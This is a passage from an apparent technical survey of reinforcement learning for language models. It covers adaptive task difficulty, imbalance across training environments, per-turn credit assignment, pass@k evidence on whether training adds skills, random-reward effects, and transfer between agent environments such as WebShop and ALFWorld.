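Once the window is full, the model has passed three of its four levels at a 90% success rate. Guo and colleagues recommend much harder tasks, with a 50% success rate, but these easier tasks are still useful because, with 16 attempts per task, 81% of groups contain at least one failure.

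Guo and colleagues reach their 50% target by different means. They train a second language model to write the tasks and reward it with

$$R_{\text{env}}=\exp\big(-\beta(\hat{p}-0.5)^2\big)$$

where p̂ is the share of a batch of tasks that the first model solved and β sets how sharply the reward falls away from the target. This could work in environments like the office calendar, where nobody has defined a ladder of levels. But the second model may write faulty tasks, and a faulty task can have a success rate near 50% as easily as a sound one.

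To test adaptive difficulty, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with no earlier reinforcement learning, on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They compared adaptive difficulty with fixed difficulty ranges of levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20, and 0 to 100. They tested the models on 4,000 new problems from the training environment, at levels 0 to 19, and on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments.

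With the range 0 to 1, the model mastered the hardest problems, the effective prompt ratio fell to zero, and learning stopped. With the wider ranges, the ratio stayed above zero but well below the adaptive version's, and the model did worse on both kinds of test. The range 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage on the first test because it almost exactly matched the levels tested, but the adaptive version still did as well or better there. The range 0 to 100 is a weak comparison because some of its problems need far more than the 8,192 tokens that the model could write. By the formula above, a sorting problem has about 350 numbers at level 50 and about 40,000 at level 100.

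For a single environment, a developer could find a good fixed range of difficulty levels by trial and error. Zeng and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical with hundreds of environments, because the same level means something different in each. Level 3 is a list of four numbers in the sorting environment, a graph with six points in the Hamiltonian path environment, and a polynomial of degree 8 in an environment where the model has to find a minimum. They trained four models on 256 environments together, and by step 400 the highest level in use ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. In the environments still at level 0, the model had never reached 90% on the easiest problems.

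They then trained the same four models on all 256 environments with a fixed range of 0 to 20, and all four did worse than with adaptive difficulty. Part of the reason is that more than a third of the levels in this range are above 12, and the adaptive runs never went above 12 in any environment. A fixed range tuned for each environment would have been a harder test of the method, but a developer would need the results of an adaptive run to choose those ranges.

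Adaptation slows as the collection grows. With 256 environments and 384 tasks per update, each environment gets one or two tasks, and about a quarter of those come from its top level, so collecting the eight tasks for one check takes around 20 updates.

### Environments that crowd out others

Environments with the same chance of selection can still have unequal influence on the model. One reason is that dynamic sampling filters out more tasks from some environments than from others. If 80% of the tasks in one environment pass the filter and 10% do in another, the first ends up with eight times as many tasks in the batch. Adaptive difficulty reduces such gaps, but it can't help an environment whose easiest tasks are still too hard.

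Differences in length also cause imbalance. The factor 1/n_i in the GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each attempt, so every attempt has the same total weight. If a puzzle answer has 200 tokens and a calendar rollout has 10,000, each token of the rollout counts for a fiftieth as much as a token of the answer. The ByteDance team found this harmful even in mathematics, because long answers full of repetition or gibberish were barely penalized. They divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so that each token counts equally. If that rule were extended to a whole batch with equal numbers of both kinds of attempt, the calendar rollouts would get 98% of the weight. A developer therefore has to choose between weighting attempts equally and weighting tokens equally.

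A shared length limit affects environments with long solutions more than others. When an attempt reaches the limit, the program cuts it off and usually scores it as a failure, even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving such attempts out of the update raised the AIME score of the ByteDance team's model from 30% to 36%. Long attempts also delay the rest of the batch, so Zeng and colleagues save unfinished ones and let the model continue them in the next step.

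Environments may also use different scoring scales. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps with this, because multiplying all the scores in a group by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. But the division also magnifies trivial differences. The sorting environment, for example, gives partial credit of (x/N)¹⁰ for x correct positions out of N, so an attempt with nine of ten positions right earns 0.35. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight earn almost nothing, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as the single full solution in the calendar example. The group also counts as useful in the effective prompt ratio, although no attempt solved the task.

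Equal selection, equal lengths and equal scales may still not balance training across task types. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured the gradient for each task type, which is the change to the weights computed from the model's attempts at those tasks. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on two mixtures, drawing each task type equally often. One mixture contained programming contests, number puzzles, competition mathematics, and questions about financial tables. The other contained two sets of hard mathematics problems and one of basic arithmetic.

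In the first mixture, the squared size of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics. In the second, it was up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for the harder problems. The arithmetic gradients were therefore up to about 5.7 times as large (√33), which in effect raised the learning rate for arithmetic by the same factor. If a developer lowers the overall learning rate to keep training on arithmetic stable, the model learns too slowly from everything else.

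The imbalance matters because the model did not learn most from the tasks with the largest gradients. Programming had among the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest gains in the second half of training, when the model had little left to learn from it. When Wu and colleagues drew tasks in proportion to the size of their gradients, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, for example from 69.7% to 66.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics mixture.

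Easy tasks dominated the updates in the second mixture, but in the first the dominant task type was programming, which wasn't easy. Rewards, advantage sizes, and the lengths of prompts and answers did not explain the differences between task types. Wu and colleagues leave a correction to future work, so it isn't known how much better a model would become with balanced gradients. Their mixtures contained only three or four task types, all with a single answer, and the imbalance could be milder or more severe in a mixture of hundreds of interactive environments.

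### Pooling scores within an environment

Cai and colleagues, who built AutoForge, changed the advantage formula to suit a mixture of environments. They still subtract the average score for the task, but divide by the standard deviation of all scores from the same environment in the batch:

$$A_{ij}^{\text{env}}=\frac{R_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}_j(R_{ij})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}(R_{ij})}$$

R_ij is the score of attempt j at task i. The mean is calculated over the attempts at task i, and the standard deviation over the attempts at every task from the same environment. Cai and colleagues do this because a standard deviation calculated from only eight attempts is unreliable, and a single unusual attempt can change it a great deal.

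Suppose a batch contains four calendar tasks with eight attempts each, and the tasks have one, four, four and seven successes. Half of the 32 attempts succeeded, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.5. The lone success on the hardest task gets an advantage of 0.875/0.5 = +1.75 instead of +2.65, and the lone failure on the easiest gets −1.75. Advantages on the two middle tasks stay at +1 and −1. Pooling therefore reduces the influence of groups with a single success or failure.

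Cai and colleagues trained on ten environments with 32 tasks per batch, about three per environment, and compared reward during training under the two formulas. Reward rose higher and fluctuated less with pooling. This is limited evidence, since reward during training doesn't show whether the finished model is better at anything else, and they report no benchmark scores for a model trained without pooling.

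There is also a limit to how much pooling can change the advantages. Cai and colleagues score attempts 0 or 1 and discard tasks where all attempts passed or all failed. In the remaining groups of eight, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. If the program discards those tasks before it pools, the pooled value is in the same range, so no advantage changes by more than a factor of about 1.5. Pooling also doesn't address the imbalance that Wu and colleagues found, because differences in the size of the advantages didn't explain it.

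### Credit over many turns

So far, every token in an attempt has had the same advantage. This is tolerable in a sorting problem, but less so in a task with many turns, where the model calls tools, reads the results, and perhaps asks the user a question. If it makes one wrong call near the end, all the correct calls before it are penalized too. Working out which steps led to the success or failure is called *credit assignment*.

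*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate advantage for each turn. Its collection has 422 environments with 4,438 tools. The pipeline that generates a task also stores a reference solution with the correct tool calls for every turn. A turn scores 1 if the model made all the reference calls with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise.

The advantage of a turn has two parts. The *local* part compares the score for that turn with the scores of the other attempts at the same turn, using the GRPO formula. The *future* part depends on what happened afterwards. For attempt i at turn t, with r as the score for a turn and T as the last turn, it starts from

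$$V_{i,t}=r_{i,t}\,\big(r_{i,t+1}+\gamma\, r_{i,t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t-1} r_{i,T}\big)$$

The discount γ is 0.5, so each later turn counts half as much as the one before it. Because of the factor r_{i,t} at the front, a wrong turn gets no credit for later successes. The program then uses the GRPO formula again to compare V with the values for the other attempts, and adds half the result to the local part.

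Suppose the model makes four attempts at a three-turn task. The table shows the advantage that each attempt's first turn would get under two methods. The first gives an attempt a score of 1 only if it solves the whole task, and the second is the turn-aware method.

| Attempt | Correct turns | Advantage from the final score | Turn-aware advantage, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | +1.73 | +1.25 |
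| B | 1, 2 | −0.58 | +0.87 |
| C | 1 | −0.58 | +0.10 |
| D | 2, 3 | −0.58 | −2.21 |

When training uses only a final score, the correct first turns of B and C get the same penalty as D's wrong first turn. The turn-aware method scores these turns differently and ranks B's above C's because B's led to another correct turn.

Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They used two benchmarks, τ²-bench and the multi-turn section of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests sequences of tool calls. They averaged each score over four runs.

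| Training | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.88% | 27.87% |
| Plain GRPO | 35.25% | 30.10% |
| Local part only | 33.75% | 27.33% |
| Local and future parts, no gate | 35.00% | 28.17% |
| Full method | 37.50% | 32.37% |

The full method beat plain GRPO by a little over two points on both benchmarks. On BFCL, training in the environments with plain GRPO accounted for 6.4 of the full method's 8.6-point improvement. Both incomplete versions did worse than plain GRPO, so more detailed feedback doesn't always help. Giving a model credit only for the current turn rewards it less for gathering information it will need later. The full method's advantage also varied by model. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO was slightly ahead on BFCL, at 28.50% against 28.25%, and about a point behind on τ²-bench.

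The method is also stricter than the calendar environment, which accepts any sequence of calls that reaches the right final state. Here, a model that makes valid calls that differ from the reference scores 0 for those turns, and the gate removes any credit for the success that follows. Someone also has to supply a correct reference for every turn. Zhou and colleagues can do this because their pipeline starts from a sequence of tool calls and writes the task to fit, but a bug report from a real repository comes with no such sequence.

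## Whether training adds new skills or makes existing ones more reliable

A model usually scores higher after reinforcement learning. It may have learned to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or it may now solve most of the time what it used to solve once in fifty attempts. Either change raises the average score. To tell them apart, researchers give the trained model and the *base model* (the version before reinforcement learning) many attempts at each task and compare which tasks each solves at least once.

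### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Averaged over all the tasks in a test, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@100 is roughly the share of tasks the model can solve at all.

In an invented example, a base model solves each task in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 70% of the tasks in 80% of attempts and never solves the rest.

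| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 56% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |

The trained model solves almost no additional tasks after the first few attempts, because it either solves a task quickly or can't solve it. The base model has a small chance of solving any task, so the share it solves keeps rising with more attempts and passes the trained model's at about 60. Training has made the model far more useful, but the base model could already solve every task the trained model can, and the trained model can no longer solve the other 30%.

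In a real test nobody knows p. Researchers draw n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures.

Zero successes don't prove that a skill is absent. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle the base model can write any solution. Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%. A "new" skill in this debate is therefore one that the base model didn't show in a stated number of attempts.

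### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they tested three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

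They also listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

A model with a thousand attempts can guess some answers correctly, and the mathematics verifier reads only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six problems, and from the trained model for four of six. These judgements may be a little generous. In one solution they print as correct, about the possessions of 900 residents, the base model adds four numbers to get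 1,924 instead of 2,024, then reaches the right answer because a second error of 100 in the next sum cancels the first. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where an answer has to pass a test suite, and the curves crossed there too.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
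|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell another 4.4. A developer could have stopped at about step 150 and kept nearly all of the base model's ability to solve problems within 256 attempts.

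These results are discouraging for teaching a model skills that its base version lacks. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, gave similar results. *Distillation*, in which a model learns by imitating solutions from a stronger one, did raise the whole curve. But the reinforcement learning runs were fairly short and every task ended with a single answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training or interaction over many turns might go further.

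### Longer training on more varied tasks

NVIDIA tried longer training in its ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), its report on the resulting model, describes a run of about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, and 96 kinds of logic puzzle. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

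Long runs tend to stall because of the penalty for moving away from the frozen starting model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this penalty keeps growing until it outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically replaces the frozen copy with a recent version of the model being trained. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on the logic puzzles.

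Gains in pass@1 are consistent with either side of the dispute. The ProRL team also reported that long training let the model solve problems that the base model could not. According to Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the ProRL team believes the pattern that Yue and colleagues found is limited to specialized domains in which the base model was already well trained.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues, including four of ProRL's developers, tested that claim with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model alone solved 48, and the base model alone solved 175. Some of these differences are luck, since a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts on average will fail all 8,000 about a third of the time. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, rather than 48 gains and 175 losses.

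Some of the detailed results support the ProRL team. The first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points and continuing one-dimensional patterns. Of the second version's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, though it also lost 113 questions there. In other cases, the base model already had the apparently new skill. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, pass@1 rose from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

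Allowing a very large number of attempts favours a model whose answers vary, especially when there are few possible answers. In one puzzle where the base model overtook ProRL, the task is to name how two people are related, and a model that tries enough different words will eventually hit the right one. The losses may therefore overstate how much ability disappeared. This objection applies less to the gains, but they make up only about 2% of the questions that the ProRL model solved. Long, varied training can apparently add a few skills that the base model didn't show in thousands of attempts.

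### Tasks with many steps

Work on agents in 2026 gives more support to the view that training adds new skills. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. One test used 100 questions that needed two lookups in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With one attempt per question, the base model scored slightly higher, at 36.3% to the trained model's 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the base model overtaking the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

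This difference is small. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not and missed one that the base model solved, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. On 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The 64 attempts are also far fewer than the thousands used to test ProRL. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which the trained agent relies more on whichever of the base model's strategies tend to lead to a correct answer.

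*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from four environments: a grid of ice with holes to avoid, programming over several turns, database queries, and the function-calling tasks of BFCL. Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained in these environments, and they continued to outperform their untrained versions as the number of attempts grew. With eight attempts, for example, training raised the smaller model's success rate in the programming environment from 48.3% to 59.0%.

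The trained model's individual actions were no better than the base model's, however. Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations and scored their next steps. The trained model's step was better in 46.8% of situations in the programming environment and 42.8% in the ice environment. In a separate test on terminal tasks, the base model gave the trained model's actions nearly as high a probability as its own.

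*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for how a model can gain a skill without learning any new step. A model completes a long task only if it gets every step right, so the probabilities multiply. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. In a test with 64 attempts, the first model would nearly always fail every attempt and be recorded as unable to do the task, although it can do each step.

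Training can make a long task possible in practice if the model already manages each step occasionally. Whether that counts as a new skill depends partly on how the term is defined. But if the model can't do one of the steps at all, making the others more reliable doesn't help. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) still describes trained models as largely confined to the limits of the base model.

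### Tasks the model never solves

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores 0, so group size matters a great deal for rare skills. A solution that the model finds once in 500 attempts appears in about 3% of groups of 16 and 64% of groups of 512. *BroRL* (2025) tested larger groups on a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per task barely raised its mathematics average, from 61.7 to 62.0, while 512 attempts per task brought larger gains in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Larger groups don't help when the model has practically no chance of finding a solution.

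Partial credit can help. In a programming task, the verifier can reward each test the code passes, so attempts that all fail overall can still get different scores. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned tasks they had never solved at the start, provided the reward was fine-grained enough.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made little progress for a long time on a synthetic family of programming puzzles, then improved abruptly until it solved most of its training tasks. The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model and in a task about simulating bouncing balls. The paper interprets this as the discovery of new procedures. These results are the best evidence here that training can add skills the base model lacked, but they come from narrow families of tasks,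 and in one case performance collapsed when training continued.

Easier versions of a task may be another way to teach a model a new skill, which is part of the reason to raise the difficulty as the model improves. A model that never sorts 20 numbers correctly may sort five, and practice at that level can make six possible. A single hard bug in a repository has no easier versions unless someone creates them. Without partial credit or easier versions, having the model imitate a stronger model or a person is the more promising way to introduce the skill.

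### Weights and reasoning habits

Reinforcement learning changes a minority of a model's weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms and found that 5% to 30% of the weights had changed appreciably. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range for reinforcement learning, but 85% to 95% for supervised fine-tuning.

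The small share of weights that changed doesn't show whether training can add a missing skill. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 5% is still 350 million weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also found changes in nearly every weight matrix, and these were nearly full-rank, meaning that a few simple directions could not summarise them. Changes this extensive could add new skills as well as adjust existing ones.

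Base models already check their work and go back after a mistake some of the time, habits that some researchers expected reinforcement learning to create. In the solution about the 900 residents, the base model gets a negative number of people, writes that this is impossible, and starts again. It then finds another contradiction and tries a third approach.

Training improves the ability to recover from mistakes, at least in agents. Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action into rollouts and compared what the base and trained versions of a model did next. After the error, the trained version chose the better step in about two thirds of cases. It completed 38.5% of programming tasks from these faulty positions, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

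Recovering from mistakes uses up turns, though. With only a quarter of the usual turns and eight attempts, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% in the programming environment, compared with 34.0% for its base model. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the trained model's score under the reduced limit rose to 38.1%, with no loss at the full limit. An agent that fixes its mistakes later is also a poor choice for tasks where mistakes can't be undone, such as making payments.

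The evidence that models learn to split problems into parts is weaker. The questions with two dependent lookups require this, but the trained agent in Zhai and colleagues' experiment levelled off at the same number of searches as the base model. The trained agent's successful attempts were unfamiliar to the base model mostly in how the agent reasoned about the results, and much less in what it searched for. Longer answers are also an unreliable sign of better habits. In one stage of ProRL's training, scores rose while answer length stayed about the same. In another, answers suddenly became longer mainly because the model was repeating itself and failing to stop.

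### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Random rewards favour no particular answer, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clip function in GRPO. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the usual settings put the upper limit above 1, where it has no effect, and the lower limit at 0.72. Increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely become likelier. One habit that became more common in this model was reasoning in program code, which evidently suited the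 problems.

Later work has narrowed this finding. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and even the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen much of the older MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

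The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a critique of papers whose figures for untrained models differ from official or standardized results. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that, without any training, a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. That is close to the gain from random rewards, which suggests that much of the improvement came from getting the model to use what it already knew.

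Leaked problems and low starting scores may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even without leaked problems, and that the added confidence from clipping doesn't fully explain the gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the information in the prompt also matters. When one OLMo-2 model was trained on strings of random tokens, the result depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before them.

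Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so they can't guide a model towards a skill it lacks, which makes them a useful control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proposes training on random rewards to measure how well a model can perform without feedback on correctness. In the original MATH-500 experiment, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

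## How far training in one environment carries over to another

Training a model in one environment often raises its score there by 40 points or more. Its scores in other environments usually change by less than ten points, and sometimes they fall. In early 2026, Xi and colleagues found small average gains in unfamiliar environments, while Liu and colleagues found losses.

### Five environments, one at a time

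Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, in one environment per run, and tested every trained model in all five of their environments. These were WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, which appeared above, plus SearchQA, where the model answers questions using a search engine, and TextCraft, where it works out how to make items from the game Minecraft. The table shows the larger model's average scores over eight attempts per task, with the training environment in bold.

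| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training the larger model in one environment raised its score there by an average of 41 points and its scores in the other environments by an average of 3.4. For the smaller model, the average gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Of the two models' 40 scores in unseen environments, 28 rose and 12 fell.

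The gain in unseen environments depended heavily on which environment the model was tested in. When the larger model trained in another environment, its BabyAI score rose by 10.6 points on average, which accounts for more than 60% of its net gain. Its average SearchQA score didn't change, and its average ALFWorld score fell by 1.4 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easier to transfer to because they require little background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA have strict rules for actions and provide little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action.

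The models did much better on new tasks in a familiar environment than in new environments. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Most of what it learned applied across WebShop tasks but not to other environments.

### Skills that two environments share

Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, the biggest gain in any unseen environment. In one shopping task that Xi and colleagues give as an example, the untrained model pasted the whole request into the search bar, got many irrelevant products, and chose one from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item. In both environments, the model needs to write short, precise queries and pick out the relevant part of a long page of results.

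This explanation fits the smaller model less well. Training in SearchQA raised its WebShop score by 7.7 points, but training on household chores in ALFWorld raised it by 6.6, and training to move around BabyAI's grid raised it by 13.1. Some of the gain probably comes from a skill more basic than search, such as giving one usable action per turn. In the other direction, training in WebShop raised SearchQA scores by only about 2 points in either model, but there was less to gain, since training in SearchQA itself added only 15 to 18 points.

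*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) tests more cleanly whether a skill can carry over without any shared facts. A program generates fictional worlds from rules, and the agent searches articles about each world to answer questions that need several lookups. Agents trained this way improved on real-world search benchmarks, and on newer benchmarks they often did better than agents trained on real-world data. The number of lookups per question mattered more for transfer than added constraints or comparisons did. However, the agents did the same kind of job in both settings, so this is closer to transfer between similar tasks than to transfer to a different kind of task.

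Training in one environment may carry over only a little to another, even when the two are similar. In *State2State* (2026), reinforcement learning on human-written tasks in SciWorld, the simulated laboratory, helped only a little in ALFWorld, although both involve finding and handling objects in rooms. The same number of training steps helped more when the model was trained to reach states collected by exploring the laboratory.

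Learning to predict an environment may carry over more readily than learning to act in one. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a model trained by reinforcement learning only to predict a terminal's replies improved by 14.2 points on that task. It also improved at predicting the results of actions in code repositories (by 11.5 points), web search (11.8), and other tools (5.0). The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within the first ten updates, and the model had no previous training as a simulator, so it may partly have learned how to answer this kind of question.

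### Dependence on a list of actions

The worst transfer in the table is from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Of the five environments, only BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, such as "go to red ball 1". Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list and couldn't produce valid actions without it.

Some of their other results don't fit this explanation. The smaller model had the same kind of training in BabyAI, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also lack a list and are stricter about invalid actions than WebShop is. A researcher could test the explanation directly by hiding the list during BabyAI training, or adding one to WebShop, and checking whether the loss disappears.

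Training in WebShop before BabyAI prevented the damage. The larger model's WebShop score stayed at 86.4 when it trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI, but fell from 38.3 to 23.0 when it trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI. Habits learned in BabyAI apparently do more harm when the model has not already learned how the shop works.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts into eight types. In every setting, more than 10% of failures were *confirmation bias*, in which the agent became convinced that it had the answer and stopped checking. In WebShop, self-contradiction and forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. Because agents trained in WebShop fail much less often there, the relative difference is even larger when these errors are measured as a share of all attempts. In SearchQA, more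 than a fifth of failures came from guessing instead of searching, whether or not the agent had trained there.

### Four environments with mostly losses

Liu and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target. They averaged each result over the last four saved versions of the model from each of three runs.

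The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little ability there to lose. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They gave start A 20 updates of reinforcement learning in WebShop. Start B imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld and start A's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop in a supervised warm-up. The table shows success rates in percent, again with the training environment in bold.

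| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| A | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| A | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| A | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| B | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| B | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| B | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
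| B | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| B | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Of the 18 results outside the training environment, 16 are below the starting rate. The average drop was about 10 points from start A and 4 points from start B. Some of the smaller drops may be noise. All eight starting rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each came from 128 attempts. A rate based on so few attempts is typically off by 3 or 4 points, which can't explain a drop from 34.4% to 15%.

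### Why a box puzzle did better than household chores

Liu and colleagues ranked the training environments by how well models trained in each one performed in the others. For models from start B, SciWorld ranked first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. They attribute the ranking to two properties.

*State information richness* is the amount of information the model has to process at each step, measured by the average number of characters in the state. *Planning complexity* is the difficulty of making a plan with many steps, measured by the average number of steps across 128 attempts, with each failed attempt counted as 50 steps.

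| Environment | Characters per state | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

In Sokoban, the model has to locate the player, the box, the target and the walls in a list of coordinates and plan ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. WebShop has long pages but mostly requires checking one product after another. ALFWorld's tasks take more planning, but its descriptions are short. On this view, practice at reading dense information and planning ahead carries over better than familiarity with realistic settings.

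Training on Sokoban lowered success on SciWorld less than training on ALFWorld did, even though SciWorld's tasks look much more like ALFWorld's than like a box puzzle. Models from start B began with an 18.0% success rate on SciWorld, which fell to 13.0% when they were trained on Sokoban and to 10.0% when they were trained on ALFWorld. The rate was 13.8% after training on WebShop, which has the lowest planning complexity of the four environments.

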